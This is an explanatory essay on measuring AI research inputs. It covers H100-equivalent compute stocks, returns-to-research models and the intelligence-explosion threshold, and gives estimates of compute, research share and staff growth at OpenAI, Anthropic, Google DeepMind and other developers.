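# The growth of AI companies' compute and staff, the shrinking share of academia, and the measurement of AI research inputs

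## What is a compute stock, and why count the inputs to AI research?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop AI models using mainly the labour of researchers and engineers and the computing power of specialised chips, known as compute. Both have grown very quickly at the leading companies. Universities and governments also do AI research, but they hold a shrinking share of the large machines, and few of the best-known models now come from them. Economists and forecasters count these inputs to estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces, which affects how fast AI might improve if AI systems took over the research. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, published an essay on this problem by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill suspected that estimates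 based on the companies alone make research look less productive than it is.

### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training or running a model. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number, so a quoted speed is hard to interpret without the precision. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4.

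For large jobs, companies network thousands of chips into a GPU cluster, also called an AI supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 of them. To be included, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI training and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. In the dataset, a cluster's performance is the sum of its chips' advertised maximum speeds. Colossus, which belonged to the company xAI and ranked first in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 10¹⁵ (a million billion) per chip.

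Most large fleets mix several makes and generations of chip, so analysts convert the chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

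Converting chip counts to H100e can change a comparison a lot. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Google received about 416,000 TPU v5es, a cheaper chip, while Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s. Google's total was three quarters of Nvidia's by chip count but less than a sixth in H100e, at about 83,000 against 551,000.

H100e is based on a chip's specified peak speed, so it leaves out the time real chips spend waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The H200, for example, has more memory than the H100 but counts as exactly one H100e because its peak speed is the same. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication in inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute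 grew 2.6-fold. Growth in H100e may therefore badly understate growth in useful work, at least for some kinds of work.

### Stocks, flows and rented chips

A compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips an organisation can use at a given moment. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the chips delivered in a quarter, the chip-hours available in a year or the dollars spent. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. As an example of a flow, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure in 2026 at just under $10 billion.

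When growth is steady, the growth rate is almost the same whether we measure a company's stock or its chip-hours. Suppose the stock rises smoothly from 100,000 to 300,000 H100e over a year. It averages about 182,000 H100e over that year, which provides about 1.6 billion H100e-hours. If the stock triples again the next year, the chip-hours triple too.

When growth changes pace, the stock of compute and the additions to it grow at different rates. If a company starts with 1 million H100e and adds 2 million in one year and 4 million in the next, its additions double, while its stock grows 2.3-fold in the second year, from 3 million to 7 million. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A surge like the one in 2023 continues to affect the stock's growth rate for some time after growth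 in additions has slowed.

Spending differs from both because computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, which is about 1.3-fold a year. A company that triples its yearly spending on new chips can buy about four times as much computing capacity if the prices it pays follow that trend, though rental prices may not.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute that leading developers use, rather than what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a ranking by ownership would put them much too low. Google rents out much of its compute or puts it to other internal uses, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot draw on all of it.

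Research inputs should be measured by the compute that companies use, but outsiders can hardly observe this. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often has to estimate their compute from the electrical power of data centres or from reported spending. It considers its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta especially uncertain. A large part of the compute a company uses also goes to serving customers rather than to research.

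### Growth rates in logarithms

People usually state growth in compute as a yearly factor, such as 2x or 3x. Economists prefer to calculate with the log growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of that factor.

| Growth factor per year | Log growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 3x | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 4x | 1.39 | 6 months |

The log rate differs from the percentage increase. A quantity that doubles grows by 100% and one that quadruples grows by 300%, even though quadrupling is doubling twice. The log rate for quadrupling (1.39) is twice the log rate for doubling (0.69).

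Log rates are convenient mainly because they add where growth factors multiply. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. The log rate for 1.6-fold growth is 0.47, so the two together give 0.94, or 2.56-fold growth. This is close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth they measured for the clusters as a whole. Log rates also make it easy to average inputs that grow at different speeds. If staff double while compute quadruples, the midpoint of the log rates is 1.04, or 2.8-fold growth. Any real combination of staff and compute needs weights that reflect how much each contributes.

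### From research effort to better algorithms

The usual measure of AI research output is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers in 2025 can match a 2024 model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an average of about 2.5-fold a year (the natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, or 0.94 a year over seven years). The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because some of these gains, possibly most, come from better training data.

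To connect effort with efficiency, researchers borrow a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy. In the version used in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort (labour and compute combined) and θ is a scale constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort achieves at a given moment. It is below 1 if, for example, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, each gain in efficiency makes the next proportional gain require more effort, because people have already found the easy ideas.

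Now suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate. The left side of the equation stays put, so the growth of E^λ has to cancel the decline of A^(−β) exactly. That happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives the returns to research, r:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

Estimating r requires only two log growth rates, not separate values of λ and β, as long as growth was steady over the period. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

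The value of r varies a lot between fields. Epoch AI cites a figure of about 0.32 for the United States economy from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With returns that low, doubling productivity takes almost nine times the research effort. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, Epoch AI's own estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a doubling takes about 2.3 times the effort. Stockfish is unusually well suited to estimating r because its developers estimate the gain in playing strength from each update and log the tests they run on proposed changes, which can serve as a proxy for research effort.

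Frontier AI has no such record. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation in which efficiency and effort both triple every year, so r is 1.10 divided by 1.10, or 1. If effort had only doubled, the same efficiency gains would imply an r of 1.6. If it had quadrupled, r would be 0.8. The practical reason to count inputs carefully is that a seemingly modest error in a growth factor can move the estimate of r across 1.

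Estimates of research output are no more certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho estimates that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. With effort tripling each year, the central estimate would make r about 2.1. Ho also argues that much of the measured gain may come from applying a few innovations at ever larger scale. Those gains depend on bigger training runs, so crediting them to research effort inflates r.

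To see why the value 1 matters, suppose that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When their algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice the research effort. According to the equation, this multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, while the increased difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

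Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that r is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the infinite series of doublings would in theory finish in less than eight years. If β is 1.25 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress continues but slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, or informally "foom", as opposed to "fizzle".

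An estimate of r slightly above 1 is weaker evidence for an explosion than the algebra implies, because the result depends on several assumptions. The simple model assumes that research consists only of thinking. If new algorithms also need large experiments, and the compute those experiments need does not fall much, the model overstates the case for acceleration, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, which understates the case, because a growing stock would add research effort by itself. The threshold is exact if A stands for efficiency in running models, since that determines how many AI researchers a chip can host. But most estimates for AI measure efficiency in training, and Ho and Whitfill point out that the threshold then holds only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute. They also doubt that a model built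 for economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year can be extrapolated this far.

### The four observations

Ho and Whitfill tried two measures of the research effort behind language models: the number of published papers on language processing, and a function of OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Both leave out spillovers, meaning progress in one organisation or field that comes from research done in another. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network. Residual connections owe a great deal to work on computer vision, which a count of language papers excludes. OpenAI also builds on academic research, which a measure of its own staff and compute doesn't include.

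Adding academia to the count would take a history of how much compute academic researchers have had, and Ho and Whitfill knew of none. In a footnote they fall back on four observations:

- OpenAI had more than doubled its compute stock in the previous year.
- AI companies were almost doubling their staff each year.
- Private companies owned an increasing share of GPU clusters.
- Academia's share of notable machine learning models had fallen. (Notable models are those in a dataset that Epoch AI curates, with criteria such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation.)

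These four numbers measure different things. OpenAI's compute and the companies' staff are inputs with growth rates, the ownership of clusters shows how a stock is divided, and models are an output of research. None of the four is a growth rate for academic labour or academic compute. A share can also fall while the amount behind it grows fast. If universities double their chips while companies triple theirs, the universities' share goes down.

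Ho and Whitfill infer from the four together that labour and compute have grown more slowly across OpenAI and academia combined than at OpenAI alone. Slower growth in effort for the same growth in algorithmic efficiency means a higher r.

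## How much compute does OpenAI have, and how much of it goes to research?

Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had more than doubled its compute stock in the previous year. OpenAI has since published figures that suggest much faster growth. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Friar argued that revenue follows compute, since annualised revenue had risen about tenfold over the same two years, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. That argument gives OpenAI some reason to report large numbers. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its power capacity over several years, so its figures are the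 best available record of how fast such a company's compute grows.

### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Gigawatts measure how much electricity the machines can draw. The amount of computation they can do with it depends on the chips, and OpenAI has not published a list of its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the most detailed conversion from power to computation.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power, which is the power its computers use. A data centre's total draw is roughly 1.1 to 1.7 times as high because it includes cooling and other equipment. Technology companies usually quote IT power, and if OpenAI meant total draw, it would have surprisingly little compute at the end of 2025, just over 1 million H100e.

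Epoch AI then has to guess which chips use this power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so the chips it added in 2023 were presumably still in its fleet in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It divides the added power between models in proportion to the total power that the chips sold of each model would draw. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s, the previous generation, that need 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts (MW) that year, Epoch AI would count 60 MW as H100s and 40 MW as A100s.

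The last step is to convert megawatts into a number of chips. In a standard server, each H100 accounts for 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI adds about 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of about 1,450 watts. For a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, the total is about 2,090 watts. A megawatt runs about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s. But each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s supplies about 1,210 H100e, 76% more than a megawatt of H100s.

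Adding up the chips from each year gives these central estimates for OpenAI:

| End of year | Power | Compute stock | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 920 |

For a sense of scale, Epoch AI says that 1 million H100e could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023.)

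OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Electrical power rose 9.5-fold over the two years, or about 3.1-fold a year, and the compute supplied by each megawatt rose by about a third a year. Together, these gave about 4.1-fold yearly growth in H100e, or about 17-fold over the whole period. The log growth rate was 1.41 a year, compared with 0.69 for a yearly doubling. "More than doubled" was true, but using a factor of 2 in the formula for returns to research would understate the growth rate by about half.

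Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 was between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100e. To get this range, it drew many random values for the uncertain inputs, recalculated the stock each time and took the middle 90% of the results. The growth rate is more certain than the range might suggest, because some possible errors affect every year alike. For example, if OpenAI's figures included cooling all along, each year's stock would be smaller but growth would hardly change.

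OpenAI appears to have rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the 0.2 GW for 2023 could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. With the same allowance for 2024, power might have grown as little as 2.2-fold or as much as 4.3-fold that year. Rounding matters much less for 2025, when growth could have been anywhere from about 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold. The chip mix is a bigger source of uncertainty for that year, because Nvidia only began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. If OpenAI's suppliers were slow to install them, its 2025 additions contained more of the older, less efficient Hopper chips.

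### What OpenAI pays for compute

OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its spending on cloud compute, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A growing company spends more per month at the end of the year than it did on average over the year, so Epoch AI estimates the year-end rate of spending and divides it by the hourly price of renting a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million, compared with 1.74 million from the power figures. The two calculations share few inputs, so their agreement is good evidence that both estimates are about right.

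The spending and power estimates agree less well for 2024. The estimate based on spending is 506,000 H100e at the end of that year (297,000 to 773,000), while the one based on power is about 385,000. The ranges overlap, but the central estimates imply 3.2-fold growth during 2025 from spending and 4.5-fold from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly and the spending method needs more assumptions to turn yearly totals into year-end rates.

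A rough calculation suggests that the power method may underestimate OpenAI's compute in 2024. If its stock of chips grew smoothly within each year, OpenAI had about 214,000 H100e on average in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. Its bills would then come to about $3.60 per H100e-hour in 2024 and $2.10 in 2025. But according to Epoch AI, the price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. OpenAI may still have been paying for older contracts and older chips, or the bill may have covered more than chip time. Alternatively, it may have had more chips than the power figures suggest, in which case its compute grew less than 4.5-fold in 2025, though still well over twofold.

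Nvidia's annual report gives a less precise indication of OpenAI's size. Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, generated a meaningful part of Nvidia's revenue through purchases of cloud services in the year to January 2026.

OpenAI has not yet given a new power figure for 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about three times what it spent in 2025, and enough for roughly four times the computing power if prices kept falling at their usual pace. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, which also suggests another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e for OpenAI.

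Anthropic's compute spending has been growing even faster than OpenAI's. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at 3x a year. Anthropic's reported spending rose almost sixfold in 2024, from $433 million to $2.5 billion, and then 2.7-fold in 2025, to $6.8 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent more than twenty times as much as in all of 2023.

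The 2026 spending figures are not a reliable measure of growth in capacity, because prices also rose. Epoch AI noted in May that the cost of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic published its accounts as it prepared to go public, and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the filing, puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion. This included $5 billion in short-term commitments, at markedly higher prices than Anthropic pays for similar compute under multi-year contracts.

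Compute prices have risen since 2024. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100e. That comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. Compute grew faster than spending in 2024 and 2025, but for a company that had to buy in a hurry in 2026, it may well have grown more slowly than spending.

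### What the capacity figures leave out

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for customers who buy access through Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI's power figures probably exclude these servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought that including them might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute and at most 50%; by September it treated 25% as a high estimate. Whether to include them depends partly on how OpenAI's compute is defined. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from these sales, but has received none since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. It seems right to leave the servers out when measuring research effort, because OpenAI can't use them for experiments.

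This makes the comparison with Anthropic slightly unfair. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all of the revenue, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's compute. That compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

All of these estimates describe the capacity available to a company. Epoch AI does not try to model how much of the time the chips are busy. If OpenAI kept its chips running for more of the day, its research would get more computation from the same stock, but the H100e series would not change.

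Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that growth in H100e also understates growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. If OpenAI's fleet changed in a similar way, its capacity to serve agents to customers has grown a good deal faster than fourfold a year, and so has its capacity for experiments that consist largely of running models. But Li's result is for inference on all the world's chips, and there's no reason to expect the same extra growth for training, so it can't simply serve as a correction to OpenAI's research compute.

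### How the other leading developers compare

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer covered five developers when it launched in September 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The table shows its central estimates in H100e, with 90% ranges in parentheses. The growth column divides the later central estimate by the earlier one.

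| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 4.0x |
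| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79 million) | 3.1x |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later, a 4.2-fold increase, so OpenAI's growth was not unusual for a leading developer. The ranking is much less certain. OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the range for DeepMind is so wide that DeepMind could equally have had the most compute of the five.

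Epoch AI is most confident about its estimate for SpaceXAI, since most of the company's chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and it has published many details about them. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs at the end of 2025, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 more Blackwells. Together these come to about 554,000 H100e. The main uncertainties are how much cloud capacity SpaceXAI rented and whether part of the second phase of Colossus 2 was already running. The article that launched the explorer gave a slightly lower total of 615,000. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

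The main evidence on Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had an obvious motive to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI also assumes that about half of the power fed Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's compute by only 15%.

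Independent evidence supports a figure of this size. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably also had most or all of a 200,000 H100e site in Mississippi. It rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere too, so a total above 1 million H100e is easy to believe.

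Anthropic's cloud spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet supposedly had about 75% as much power at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, that its Amazon and Google chips may be cheaper, or that the companies may count costs differently.

The discrepancy matters for Anthropic's 5.7-fold growth in the table. Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic in 2024, so it estimated that the company was spending $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, and divided this by $1.95 an hour and the 8,760 hours in a year to get 209,000 H100e. The growth rate therefore compares a 2024 estimate based on spending with a later one based on power. The spending method gave a higher 2024 figure for OpenAI than the power method did, but the direction of any error for Anthropic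 is unknown. I would treat 5.7x as a sign that Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI and put little weight on the exact number.

For Google DeepMind and Meta, the number of chips is fairly clear, but the AI division's share of them is not. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and some of the other half goes to advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which comes to 46% of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100e.

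The calculation for Meta is similar. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI calls this split "vibe-sy", and Meta publishes no figures on it.

The growth rates for these two labs are less informative than they seem. Google did not say how it divided its compute in 2024, so Epoch AI applied its 2025 guess about the split to 2024, with a wider range. DeepMind's 3.8-fold growth therefore comes almost entirely from the 3.6-fold growth of Google's whole operational fleet. The estimate would not show a large shift of Google's compute to or from DeepMind during 2025.

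### Research, final training runs and customers

OpenAI has around a billion users, so much of its compute goes to serving them rather than to research.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. Only about a tenth of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The remaining $4.5 billion or so went to experimental compute, which OpenAI used to try out ideas at small scale, generate data and train models it never released. Epoch AI says the same pattern appears at other AI companies.

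Outsiders can often estimate the compute used to train a released model, but they can't see the experiments. A measure of research inputs that counted only final training runs would have missed about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It could also get the growth rate wrong if the split between experiments and final runs changes from year to year.

By 2025 research took a smaller share. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research compute at about $8 billion, half of its compute spending, which corresponds to about 900,000 H100e. For three other companies, Epoch AI has compiled spending on research compute and on inference:

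| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | about 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, so their figures are the most reliable here. Anthropic's come from press reports near the end of 2025. Its inference figure is estimated from the $4.5 billion in revenue and 40% gross margin it expected, which imply that serving customers should have cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. If that 60% included anything besides compute, inference cost less and the research share was higher.

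The research share is highest at the companies with the fewest customers. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27 million, a small fraction of what it spent on research compute, while Anthropic's revenue for the year exceeded its spending on research compute. The share should fall as a company gains customers, and at OpenAI it did. But OpenAI is the only one of the four with figures for two years, so this is weak evidence for a general trend.

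A falling research share makes research compute grow more slowly than total compute. For example, a company might have 1 million H100e and devote 70% of it to research, then a year later have 4 million H100e and devote 50% to research. Its research compute would grow 2.9-fold, from 700,000 to 2 million H100e, while its total compute quadrupled. The log growth rate would be 1.05 for research compute and 1.39 for total compute. If compute is the only research input, then for a given growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, using total compute instead of research compute would make the estimated returns to research about a quarter too low.

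Research compute grows more slowly than total compute only while its share is falling. If the share stays at 50% the following year, the two grow at the same rate again. Estimates of growth in research compute will therefore be unusually low relative to growth in the total if they cover the years when a company was acquiring its first large customer base.

OpenAI's numbers for 2025 look much like the example. If its total compute grew 4.5-fold, as the power figures suggest, and the research share fell from 5/7 to a half, research compute grew about 3.2-fold. If total compute instead grew 3.2-fold, as the spending method suggests, research compute grew only 2.3-fold. So "more than doubled" badly understates the growth of OpenAI's total compute but may be close for its research compute.

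OpenAI's spending on research compute grew even less, from $5 billion to about $8 billion, or 1.6-fold. The growth rates differ partly because each dollar bought more computing power in 2025. The dollar figures also cover whole years, while the H100e figures are for the end of the year, after most of the new chips had arrived.

Research's share of spending may also overstate its share of compute. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines. If research chips cost more per H100e, half of the money buys less than half of the compute, and Epoch AI's figure of 900,000 H100e for research is somewhat too high. OpenAI hasn't published the prices, so we can't tell by how much.

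Anthropic had about two thirds as much total compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but the gap in research compute may have been smaller. If 60% of Anthropic's compute went to research, that was about 715,000 H100e, or around four fifths of OpenAI's research compute.

DeepMind may have had at least as much research compute as OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, including staff and data. Google's own chips also cost it much less per H100e-hour (probably under $1) than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. Epoch AI infers from this, without much confidence, that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for research.

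The split between research and other uses in 2026 is harder to determine. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic says its compute spending supports research, model development, customer demand and internal use of its model Claude, but EconoTimes gives no amounts for each.

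The totals allow a rough estimate of research spending. Serving customers cost 60% of revenue in 2025. At that rate it would have taken $10.2 billion, more than the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure, so the cost of serving must have fallen relative to revenue. If it fell to 40% of revenue, about $3.1 billion was left for research, or 31% of the total. If it fell to 20%, $6.5 billion was left, or 66%. The research share could have halved since 2025 or risen slightly, so the growth of Anthropic's research compute is also uncertain.

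Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish this kind of information. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, lists compute allocation as one of three things to measure, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Anthropic also released figures on its own research compute for one week in July. Safety work used about 6% and research carried out by AI systems about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both are percentages of research compute, so they don't show how Anthropic divides its chips between research and customers.

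## How fast is the AI research workforce growing?

Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that AI companies were almost doubling their staff each year. That rate is about right for OpenAI's long-run average, too low for Anthropic and too high for Google DeepMind. It also covers all employees, including sales and administrative staff. AI research labour is harder to count, because universities have no good yearly record of their contribution and because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) began to do a noticeable part of the work in 2026.

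### How many people the companies employ

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) uses headcounts from news reports, the companies' own statements and market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ, which sell estimates of company size. Epoch AI keeps separate counts that exclude the market-research estimates. The table shows the growth rate from each dataset, with the log growth rate in parentheses.

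| Company | Staff in 2025 (Heninger) | Yearly growth (Heninger) | Yearly growth (Epoch AI's counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0x (0.69) | 1.7x (0.53) |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4x (0.88) | 3x (1.10) |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4x (0.34) | not given |

Heninger found too little data to estimate a trend for Meta's AI division, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, all of which had fewer staff than the other three.

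The three companies' combined workforce grew less than twofold a year because DeepMind is large and grew slowly. They had 16,400 staff in 2025, and Heninger's growth rates imply that they had about 9,400 a year earlier, which is 1.7-fold growth. If we use the growth rates from Epoch AI's counts and halve the staff figure for OpenAI, the estimate falls to about 1.6-fold.

None of these rates is precise. Some sources give only the year of an estimate, and Heninger dated those estimates to 1 July. Choosing a different date can change a growth rate by as much as 0.4x a year, more than the gap between the two rates for OpenAI.

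The two sets of counts differ most for OpenAI. In a comment on the post, Heninger wrote that they were similar until the end of 2023, but that the press reports have since been about half the market-research figures. The press reports therefore show slower growth for OpenAI. For Anthropic, they started out lower than Heninger's figures and have been catching up, so they show faster growth.

Heninger doesn't know why the counts for OpenAI diverged, and the market-research firms don't publish their methods. They may scrape LinkedIn profiles, where contractors and former employees can look like current staff. That could inflate the counts, but it is only a guess, and it doesn't by itself explain why the gap opened at OpenAI and not at Anthropic. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. According to *AI companies*, Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent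 staff in its database and exclude people such as part-time data contractors. The press figures are probably closer to the truth, which would mean OpenAI had roughly 3,700 employees in September 2025 rather than 7,400.

Both growth rates for OpenAI are also averages over many years, and its hiring has sped up. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's staff at 52 people in 2016, based on the organisation's tax filing. By November 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees, so its staff had grown about 1.5x a year. If it had 3,700 employees by September 2025, its staff had since grown about 2.4x a year.

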